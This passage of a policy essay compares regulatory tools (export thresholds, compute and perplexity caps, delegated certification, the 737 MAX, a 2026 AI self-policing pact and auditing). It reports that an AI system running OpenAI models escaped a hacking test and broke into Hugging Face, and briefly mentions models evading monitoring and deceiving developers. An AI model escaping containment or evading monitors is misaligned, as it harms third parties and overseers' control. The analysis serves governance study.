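The drug companies still mattered. Their objections helped weaken the draft over six years of negotiation, which made it easier to dismiss as useless. But an administration that wanted the protocol could probably have overcome their opposition, as European governments were prepared to do.

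### What companies received in return

In return for their knowledge, chemical companies helped set the limits on inspections and got a separate treaty annex on keeping their information confidential. In 2008 ICCA reported no major problems with how the OPCW's staff handled business secrets. Australia hosted eight inspections in the early years, five of them at commercial plants, and its companies did not find them overly burdensome.

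The Chemical Weapons Convention also gave chemical companies in member countries better access to markets. Three years after the treaty took effect, members had to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with countries that had not joined. When the US Senate debated ratification in 1997, the Chemical Manufacturers Association warned that staying out could cost American companies $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved the treaty 74 to 26, five days before it took effect. It added a condition that no sample collected in the United States could go to a foreign laboratory, which makes it harder for other countries to check a disputed result.

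Small firms benefited less from the arrangement. They had fewer staff to fill in the forms, and companies that made small batches to order often had to amend their reports because they could not predict the next year's products.

The biological protocol offered drug companies very little. It would not have cut off their exports if the United States stayed out, and they had no reputational damage like that from Agent Orange to repair. The protocol would have exposed their most valuable secrets to a small risk for the sake of public safety, without compensation.

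## Rules based on measurable thresholds

A threshold rule applies when a measurable quantity passes a set number. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, sets figures, such as 200 tonnes a year, that determine which plants inspectors may visit, although inspectors still need judgement once they are inside. Regulators who lack expertise like such rules because most of the hard thinking happens once, when somebody picks the number. After that, a customs officer can apply the rule without knowing how the product works, and companies can tell in advance whether it covers them. Hughes chose tonnage as the measure at the Washington naval conference for much the same reason.

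A threshold can go out of date as the technology improves, or it may never have matched the danger. U.S. limits on computer exports had both problems.

### Computer speed

During the Cold War, the United States began requiring licences to export fast computers, which can help to design weapons and break codes. In the 1990s officials measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a figure they could calculate from a machine's specifications. In 1993 the Clinton administration raised its definition of a supercomputer from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS. From 1996 it sorted countries into four tiers. The third tier contained about 50 countries, including Russia and China, and exporters needed a licence to sell them anything faster than these limits:

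| Date | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in six years, mostly because of what companies were about to sell. According to IT World Canada, the administration told Congress before the 2002 increase that machines with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would soon flood the market, and that other countries would supply them if the United States did not. But the limits often lagged behind products already on sale. In 1999, Apple advertised a desktop computer by showing it surrounded by tanks, because it was fast enough to fall under the export rules. Congress had given itself 180 days to review each increase, but cut this to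 60 days in late 2000.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, criticised how officials chose the 1996 limits on computer exports, which relied on a Stanford University study. GAO's *Export Controls* found that the study lacked evidence for its claim that exports of such computers could not be controlled, and had not examined what hostile countries could do with them. After the change, licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, and exporters took over screening their customers, which some did badly. In 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to illegally selling computers to Arzamas-16, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

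Officials justified later increases by saying that the machines had become "widely available", but GAO pointed out that they never defined the term. They had also never said which security interests the limits protected, so nobody could tell whether 28,000 MTOPS was a better limit than 20,000. In December 2000, GAO concluded that MTOPS was an "outdated and invalid" measure and that the controls no longer worked, because a buyer could link many slower computers into a cluster. The government still used MTOPS for the next two increases, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that it had not adequately justified the second. The government replaced the measure in 2006.

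Computer speed was probably never a good guide to the nuclear danger. By 2000 a good desktop computer was roughly as fast as the machines on which Americans had designed most of the warheads still in service. A new nuclear state was more likely to lack fissionable material, test data and experienced designers than computing power. Faster computers helped with other work, such as simulating weapons without testing them, so the limits may have slowed some programmes. But officials had not publicly matched particular speeds to military uses, so in practice they raised the limits whenever commercial computers reached them.

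### Key length

The limits on encryption exports used a much better measure, key length, because anyone can calculate how much work each extra bit adds for an attacker who tries every key. Under a 1992 agreement between the NSA and software companies, products with 40-bit keys could get quick approval for export. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

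The 40-bit limit on exported encryption went out of date. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to find a 40-bit key from Netscape's browser in eight days. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke another 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 machines. That month the government began to allow 56-bit exports, but only for companies that promised to add a way for police to recover keys. It dropped this condition at the end of 1998, a few months after the Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine found a 56-bit DES key, and ended the limit on key length in January 2000.

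Key length affects how easily anyone can read an encrypted message, whether a government or a criminal. A limit low enough to help the NSA therefore left customers exposed, even long after the rule ended. Export versions had also used RSA keys of only 512 bits, and many websites never switched off support for them. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick some browsers into using these old keys, which by then took several hours and about $100 of rented computing to break.

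### When there was nothing to count

Spyware has no obvious measure comparable to tonnage or key length. After the Arab uprisings of 2011, journalists and activists reported that European companies had sold surveillance tools to governments that used them against dissidents. Britain and France took the problem to the Wassenaar Arrangement, then a group of 41 countries that coordinated export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. In December 2013 the group agreed to control tools connected with "intrusion software".

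The negotiators had nothing to measure, so they described what spyware does. They defined intrusion software as software that is designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and that either extracts or changes data or alters a program's normal path so that it runs instructions from outside. The controls covered products for creating, delivering, operating or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not cover the intrusion software itself, partly so that a victim could carry an infected phone across a border.

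The description covered both spyware and ordinary security research. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually proves it by writing an exploit, a short piece of code that makes the program run instructions supplied from outside. Companies hire testers to attack their networks with similar tools. Under the new wording, explaining a flaw in detail to a manufacturer abroad could count as exporting technology for developing intrusion software. Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, and three colleagues had warned in 2014 that the definition described standard techniques that defenders also use.

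The US Commerce Department published its draft rule on 20 May 2015. The draft would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada, and officials would normally have refused one for products that could use flaws unknown to the software's maker. The department received more than 260 comments in two months, nearly all of them hostile. Google said it would need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences. American companies also discuss flaws with foreign employees, and US law can treat such a conversation in California as an export to the employee's home country. The department announced in July that it would not adopt the draft. Japan had already put the controls into effect, and that autumn HP withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal complications.

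In 2016 the US government decided to renegotiate the text itself. It added security specialists to its delegation, including Katie Moussouris, who had set up programmes that pay researchers for reporting flaws. In December 2017 the members agreed to exempt technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyberattacks. They also narrowed the wording on operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control", which security specialists use to mean directing malware remotely. The American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

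The negotiators had tried to define a harmful product by its technique, but attackers and defenders share most of their techniques. Fixing the definition meant taking purpose into account, much as the chemical treaty does. It also required people who knew how researchers work, and they could have pointed out the overlap in 2013 if the Wassenaar talks had not been confidential. Better wording would not have solved everything, because officials still had to refuse licences. The controls covered Hacking Team, one of the companies that had prompted them, but Italy gave it a broad export licence in 2015 and withdrew it only in 2016, after leaked files had revealed some of its customers.

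### Training compute in law

Legislators who wanted to regulate frontier AI could either describe the danger or set a measurable threshold. Most chose a threshold based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends this as an objective measure that lets a regulator step in early. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will do.

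The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 operations and presumes that a model above it has "high impact capabilities" (European Commission, *Article 51*). The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks, and can argue that the model is harmless despite its size. Unless that argument succeeds, the developer must test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce "systemic risks" (quoted in *Global AI Governance Overview*, 2025), report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026.

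California regulates developers of AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a report on each new model before or when they release it and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Developers with revenue of more than $500 million have further duties. President Biden's 2023 executive order had set the same threshold for reporting to the federal government, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

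The separate threshold for biology was an admission that compute alone is a poor measure of danger. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) argues more broadly that what a model learned from matters more than how much computing it used, and that a small model built for one military task can do that task better than a large general one. At the time, almost no model had reached 10^26 operations.

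Compute is also hard for outsiders to check. Unlike a battleship in a shipyard, a training run leaves few public traces, so outsiders have to estimate its compute from clues such as the model's price and speed. Anthropic said in December 2026 that public estimates of the compute behind its models had typically been too high.

### What a sixfold improvement does

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with fewer operations. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a result that needs 10^26 operations today will need a sixth of that, or about 1.7 × 10^25, after one year, and about 2.8 × 10^24 after two. The estimate is uncertain. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites studies that put the yearly gain anywhere from three to sixty times, which makes a large difference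 to how long a legal line lasts:

| Yearly gain | Operations needed after one year | After two years | Time until the result needs less than 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | about 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | about 15 months |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | about 7 months |

Anthropic's experience counts against the argument that companies will spend the savings on even larger models, keeping the most advanced ones above a fixed threshold. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes a note in which Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, says Anthropic told him in early 2025 that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model but that future ones would be much bigger. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including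 some that advanced the frontier, still used less than 10^26 operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. On a plain reading of California's law, Anthropic would not have to file a report with the state on such a model, although the largest Claude models may well be above the threshold.

The disclosure matters even more for proposed treaties that would ban large training runs but leave small computing clusters unmonitored. In a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called it "really bad news" for such treaties, because unmonitored clusters may already be large enough to train a dangerous model.

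Developers can also make a model more capable without further training, for instance by letting it reason for longer or by having it try a problem many times and keeping the best answer. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that such methods might let a model trained with 10^24 operations do what would otherwise take 10^26. The EU, US and British regimes that Ansari compares attach no duties to computing used after training.

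### Measuring the model instead

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed a measure that would take account of better algorithms. Jakub Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for tracking how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a huge collection of documents. Perplexity measures this, and a lower value means better predictions. Suppose a model gives the three words that actually come next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Multiplying the inverses gives 2 × 4 × 8 = 64, and the cube root of 64 is a perplexity of 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Researchers usually report the logarithm of this number, called pretraining loss.

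Pachocki wants AI companies to agree on a level that none of them will pass until they can understand and monitor their models better. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, backed the idea on 30 November and called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

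Perplexity has an advantage over compute because a more efficient algorithm will produce a better score with the same computing. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), welcomed the proposal and published the company's own figures, but raised three objections.

Perplexity misses everything that happens in reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as coding and gets rewarded for good results. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, says that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137 against o3's 149, so a cap on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As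 Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same on OpenAI's own perplexity chart as GPT-4, which was released nearly three years earlier. Models learned to reason through long problems during those years.

Kaplan also thinks companies could game the measure very easily. A company under a cap would want a bad score, which is much easier to arrange than a good one. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A very capable model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z. Auditors would notice this, but they would have to read the training code and data to find subtler tricks.

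The last objection is that a cap would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make models behave in ways their developers did not intend. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would track other things alongside loss, including the finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

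Even an honest comparison between companies can mislead. Models read text in chunks called tokens, and Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, observes that Anthropic's models split each word into more of them. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic's score per token looks better than it should. The British navy's "legend" tons caused similar confusion in 1927. A referee could fix the token problem fairly easily by giving every company the same text and dividing by the number of characters.

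The harder problem for a regulator is access. Companies rarely release a model straight after pretraining, so outsiders would need permission to test it. Compute at least involves chips, buildings and electricity bills that a government can demand to see. Perplexity is probably closer to what regulators care about, but using it gives up much of the simplicity that made a threshold attractive. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal if a reasonable third party judges compliance. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better algorithms under the cap. Those discoveries could be stolen, or could let the companies jump ahead as soon as the cap was lifted.

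### Thresholds as a first filter

Many defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these criticisms and claim only that training compute is a good way to choose which models to examine. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls it a "very imperfect proxy" for risk but easy to measure, and recommends against using it to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. A regulator with a small staff cannot examine every model, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists the exemption of developers below the threshold from any regulatory burden as a key advantage.

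This defence works well for the EU's rule, under which crossing 10^25 triggers tests and people who have seen the results make the final judgement. It works less well for a ban, because a ban set at the wrong level either stops a lot of harmless work or fails to stop what it was meant to stop, while a misplaced filter wastes some inspectors' time or misses some models. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which name an amount of training compute that nobody may exceed. Their limits range from 10^24 to 10^27, so the strictest would forbid a training run a thousand times smaller than the most permissive would allow.

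As computing gets cheaper, a growing number of harmless models cross a fixed threshold, which is a reason to raise it, as the United States did with MTOPS. But better algorithms allow dangerous abilities to appear in models below the threshold, which is a reason to lower it. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

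The Commission can change the threshold on its own, and the change stands unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months, or six if they ask for more time. California's legislature would have to pass a new law to change its threshold, although a state department must recommend changes every year from 2027. Both procedures are workable, but choosing a new number requires much the same knowledge that the threshold was supposed to make unnecessary. Officials have to know what models of different sizes can do, how quickly algorithms are improving and which abilities they are worried about. American officials repeatedly raised the MTOPS limits without establishing which abilities they were worried about.

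If only developers of models above the threshold have to report, the regulator learns a lot about large models but almost nothing about whether smaller ones have caught up. It could fix this by requiring test results from a sample of models just below the threshold, which would cost companies a little and help officials see when to move it. The AI Act offers a partial substitute by letting an independent scientific panel alert the Commission to a dangerous model of any size. The Commission can then impose the duties that apply above the threshold on that model's developer, but this depends on the panel finding out about the model.

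## Leaving the judgement to companies and outside auditors

A threshold can identify which AI models deserve attention, but someone still has to judge whether each one is safe. The people best able to do this usually work for the company that built the model. A regulator can ask for their advice and decide itself, or it can leave the decision to them. In delegated certification, for example, a company's own staff judge whether its product meets the rules. The regulator can also require the company to hire an outside auditor. The standard economic model of the choice between asking for advice and delegating favours delegation more often than most people would expect.

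### When to ask and when to delegate

Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied an expert who sends a decision-maker a message that the decision-maker cannot check. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in one of the proofs but showed the theorem is correct.

Suppose that a product's safety, s, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and that only the firm knows it. The regulator chooses how much permission to grant, p, and wants it to match s. The firm wants permission to be higher by an amount b, its bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance from what it wanted:

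regulator's loss = (p − s)²

firm's loss = (p − s − b)²

If b = 0.05 and the regulator believed any number it heard, a firm with a safety of 0.50 would report 0.55 and get exactly the permission it wanted. The regulator would expect this and subtract 0.05, so the firm would report 0.60, and so on. The regulator therefore cannot believe exact figures, but it can believe vague claims. When only a few claims are available, a firm that exaggerates has to jump to one that brings more permission than it wants.

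With this bias, the firm can credibly make at most three claims about safety, low, medium or high, with cut-offs at 0.133 and 0.467. The regulator grants the midpoint of the claimed range, which is 0.067 for low, 0.300 for medium and 0.733 for high. A firm exactly at the first cut-off wants 0.183, which is equally far from 0.067 and 0.300, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. Each range has to be wider than the one below it by 4b, here 0.2, so a fourth range would not fit between 0 and 1.

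A regulator in this position learns most from bad news, because the claim it hears most often, that the product is safe, covers more than half the scale and is therefore imprecise.

Without advice, the regulator always grants 0.5, and its average loss is 1/12 (about 0.083). If the firm decides, permission is always too high by b, so the loss is b². With advice, the average loss is the sum of the cubed widths of the ranges, divided by 12.

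| Firm's bias (b) | Credible claims | Loss with no advice | Loss with advice | Loss if the firm decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 0.083 | 0.043 | 0.0225 |
| 0.30 | none that tells the regulator anything | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

When a regulator asks a firm for advice, detail is lost because the regulator has good reason to distrust precise claims. Delegating the decision uses everything the firm knows but adds a steady error in the firm's favour. When the two sides want nearly the same thing, that error does less harm than the lost detail. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows more generally that delegating is better unless the conflict of interest is too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. In this example, the firm should decide until its bias reaches about 0.29, after which the regulator does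 better by guessing. A regulator that knows less should therefore accept more bias, which is an uncomfortable result for a government that lacks expertise.

Dessein found that keeping a final veto usually leaves the decision-maker worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. Many regulatory decisions are a plain yes or no. For these, *Accept or Reject* finds that when the decision-maker has no information of its own, taking the expert's advice leads to the same outcome as handing over the decision. A more biased expert then gets more bad projects approved. A regulator that signs the certificates but knows only what the company recommends has in effect delegated the decision to the company.

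### What the model omits

The firm in this model cannot prove its claims and faces no penalty for exaggerating. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this with models in which a firm can hide evidence but cannot lie. In those models, a sceptical regulator can learn almost everything. If the regulator treats silent firms as average, firms with better products will show their evidence. The firms that stay silent are then worse on average, so the best of them also have a reason to show their evidence, and this continues until only the worst are silent. This works only if the regulator understands the evidence and knows what evidence a firm should have. Fines for false statements also help, because they make large exaggerations expensive.

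The regulator may also have several advisers. The economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan showed in 2001 that consulting two experts biased in the same direction is no better than consulting only the less biased one, but that consulting both is worthwhile when their biases are opposite. An auditor who wants to please the company may therefore add little to what the company tells the regulator.

The model also assumes that the firm already knows the truth, but in practice the firm decides what to investigate. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* finds that an expert who will make the decision learns which choice is best for the expert and then makes it.

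### The 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has relied on manufacturers' engineers for certification work for decades. In 2019 its acting head told the Senate that doing all of this work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The FAA used to appoint these engineers itself, but a 2005 rule let companies choose and manage them, and Boeing received this authority in 2009. About 1,500 Boeing employees came to do this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA delegated about a third of the certification plans for the 737 MAX at first, and nearly nine-tenths by late 2016.

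The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose back down by moving the horizontal tail. The first version worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and moved the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In March 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it could repeatedly move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees. Boeing also removed a condition based on the force of the manoeuvre, so one faulty sensor could now trigger MCAS.

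The FAA group that decided what pilots had to learn did not know about the change. That month, Boeing asked the group to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the group agreed. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the group.

Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would correct a mistaken activation within about four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA that one of its test pilots had needed more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic, according to a House committee's investigation.

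Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight the following March. The two crashes killed 346 people. After the first crash, the FAA calculated that without a fix the MAX might have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

The official reviews reached different conclusions about how much delegation was to blame. An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that Boeing had given information on MCAS in pieces to separate FAA groups, so nobody there had assessed the whole system. The panel also thought the FAA had too few specialists. A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that the certification process was sound and that delegation should continue. In its report that September, the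 House committee blamed excessive delegation and "grossly insufficient oversight". It cited a 2016 internal survey in which 39 per cent of responding Boeing employees who did certification work said they had felt undue pressure.

Boeing and the FAA usually want much the same thing, because a crash also does the manufacturer great harm, so the economists' model would favour delegation. The safety record gives this some support. No passenger died in a crash of a US airline in the nine years after February 2009. But on the MAX, Boeing had promised airlines that pilots of older 737s would not need simulator training, and had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if they did. A full account of MCAS might have led the FAA to require that training, so Boeing's interests differed most from the FAA's on the facts that the FAA most needed.

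An FAA pilot could also have checked the evidence by repeating the simulator test in an afternoon. But the agency did not know about the first test, so it had no reason to treat Boeing's silence about it as a bad sign. Boeing doesn't seem to have put together everything its employees knew, either. One engineer had asked in 2015 whether a single sensor failure could set off MCAS.

### The 2020 reform

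In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA now has to approve each company employee who does certification work, and it assigns its own advisers to them. It cannot delegate work on a new safety-critical feature until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical systems and face fines if they hide information or pressure their certification staff.

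These rules address most of the specific failures on the MAX, but it is still unclear whether employees feel free to speak. In February 2024, an expert review ordered by Congress reported that Boeing's reorganisation had made retaliation against certification staff harder but not impossible. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts. This was a manufacturing failure, which a law about certifying designs could do little to prevent.

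The FAA could at least take back work it had delegated. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the final certificate for each new MAX, and FAA inspectors issued the certificates themselves until September 2025, when the agency let Boeing resume part of the work. Without those inspectors, the FAA would have had to ground new planes to cancel the delegation.

### Dependence without capture

Regulatory capture means that a regulator has come to serve the industry it oversees. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is the normal result, because a company cares far more about the rules for its own business than each voter does. Capture can also happen when people move between jobs at the regulator and in the industry. The FAA's head of safety from 2017 had managed the agency's certification of airliners and then spent four years at the aerospace industry's trade association. The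 House committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, for example on whether an engine failure could cut the MAX's rudder cables.

Capture is hard to prove, since the managers may simply have found Boeing's engineers more convincing. The regulator in the economists' model is honest and still approves things it should not, because it depends on biased information. Ethics rules and bans on moving between the regulator and the industry can reduce capture, but they don't give a regulator staff who can run the simulator test.

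Few people know frontier AI well enough to advise governments, and they change jobs often. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report that Scott Singer led, lists where its contributors went after working on it. One writer is now at Anthropic, another is at the California office that receives reports of AI incidents, and one adviser is at OpenAI. Nothing suggests that these moves affected the report, but they do show that companies, governments and auditors all recruit from the same small group.

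### The self-policing pact

The voluntary pact of 29 September 2026 leaves most of the judgement with the companies. President Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of control:

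- The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release, with attention to hacking and to biological and chemical threats.
- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An external auditor or evaluator assesses independently whether they are "operating as intended".
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

*Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (Human Resources Director, 2026) notes that the pact is not legally binding and names no auditors. Trump called it "morally binding". His argument for self-policing was partly about expertise. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) quotes him as saying that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". By the economists' reasoning, that difficulty supports delegation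 only if the companies want roughly what the public wants.

Opinions differ on the accord that top tech firms signed to police their own AI development. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) quotes Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, who thought it balanced regulation with room to innovate, including on safety. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had committed to it earlier. The accord also states that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

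*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump expected the companies to police each other. Rivals have the right expertise and a reason to look for faults. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025 and published what they found. But a company rarely sees a competitor's model before release, and all six signatories would like light regulation, so their advice on regulation has the same bias.

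The government has since added some supervision. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The administration's AI task force met the six companies in early December (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December and to meet January deadlines for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), so the auditors will start work before the standards exist.

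The phrase "operating as intended" could limit the audits a good deal, because an auditor can confirm that a company's monitoring runs as planned without showing that the plan is good enough. MCAS, for example, worked as its designers intended on both flights that crashed.

### Who pays the auditors and who picks them

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the pact's reliance on independent assessment a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so it would gain from stricter rules about who may do them, but her question is fair because the pact lets the company choose its auditor.

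The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and the auditors kept reporting figures just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran an experiment on 473 plants, published in 2013. For about half of the plants, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and other technicians repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report wrongly that a plant met the standard, and the plants polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it doesn't show how much random assignment alone mattered. Repeating measurements also requires an agreed method, which exists for smoke but not yet for many dangers of AI.

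In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a similar system for AI. They complain that claims about AI safety rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors the companies select. They want Congress to create a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each audit. They prefer this to a new regulator that does the testing itself, because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened federal agencies' independence and expertise.

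Neutral assignment directly addresses auditors' incentive to please the client. But companies would choose whether to pay the fees, and those that expect a hard audit have the most reason to stay out. The scheme would therefore need some way to press companies to join, such as a rule that agencies buy only audited models.

The clearinghouse would also need people who can tell a good auditor from a bad one. Financial auditing, which Garcia and Siegel Singh use as a model, shows how difficult this is. In 2002, after Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. In its 2023 inspections, the board found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion in 46 per cent of the audits it reviewed. That is a poor result for a profession more than a century old, although nobody would have known the figure without the inspections.

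### Access and competence

An auditor who can only send questions to a finished model sees what an ordinary user sees. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that a rigorous audit also requires access to the model's internal workings and to documents on how the company trained and tested it. The published descriptions of the pact include no minimum level of access.

In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) compares current tests to inspecting a computer chip only at the end of the production line, when it is too late to learn which step went wrong. Taylor set up the government centre that became CAISI and now runs an AI company. He thinks his biggest mistake was not placing evaluators inside the laboratories, which his team had neither the money nor the access to do. Embedded staff would pick up tacit knowledge and might notice problems that nobody had thought to report.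 But they would share offices, and possibly future employers, with the people they were checking, so someone outside the laboratories would have to rotate them and read their reports.

Even a company with full access to its model can miss what the model is doing. In July 2026 a system running OpenAI models escaped from a test of its hacking abilities and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Taylor, Hugging Face noticed and stopped the break-in, and OpenAI took another five days to work out that it came from its own test. An auditor who relied on OpenAI's records during those days would have found nothing wrong.

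Accounting and security firms or small specialist groups could do the audits. The firms have rules on independence and plenty of staff, but little experience of testing whether a model will deceive its developers. The specialist groups know much more about such testing. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do, says it has not taken payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free access and computing credits. This avoids one conflict of interest, but METR still depends on companies for future access.

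### Licensed private verifiers

In 2019 Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later helped found Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets". The government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire one. The private regulators could pay market salaries and change their methods quickly, and officials would only have to judge results. The 2025 text of a California bill, SB 813, proposed licensed verifiers that companies could choose to use. A company that passed would receive some protection from lawsuits.

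Critics expect companies to pick the most lenient verifier. Their usual example is credit rating agencies, which the sellers of mortgage securities chose and paid. The official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Protecting companies from lawsuits makes the problem worse, because the threat of being sued is one of the few pressures on them that do not require an expert regulator.

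Hadfield and Clark would have the government take away the licence of a verifier whose clients caused too much harm. This could work for frequent, visible harms such as fraud or car accidents. It is much less convincing for rare catastrophes, because a careless verifier could have the same record as a careful one until one happened. Officials would therefore have to judge the verifiers' methods, which requires the expertise the scheme was meant to make unnecessary.

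Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested an industry body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. AI companies would fund it and volunteer their models for testing up to thirty days before release. Taylor objects that this puts the measurement inside the institutions being measured. Brokers who deal with the public also generally have to join FINRA, and a federal agency approves its rules. The proposed body would lack these powers.

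### California's first year of "trust but verify"

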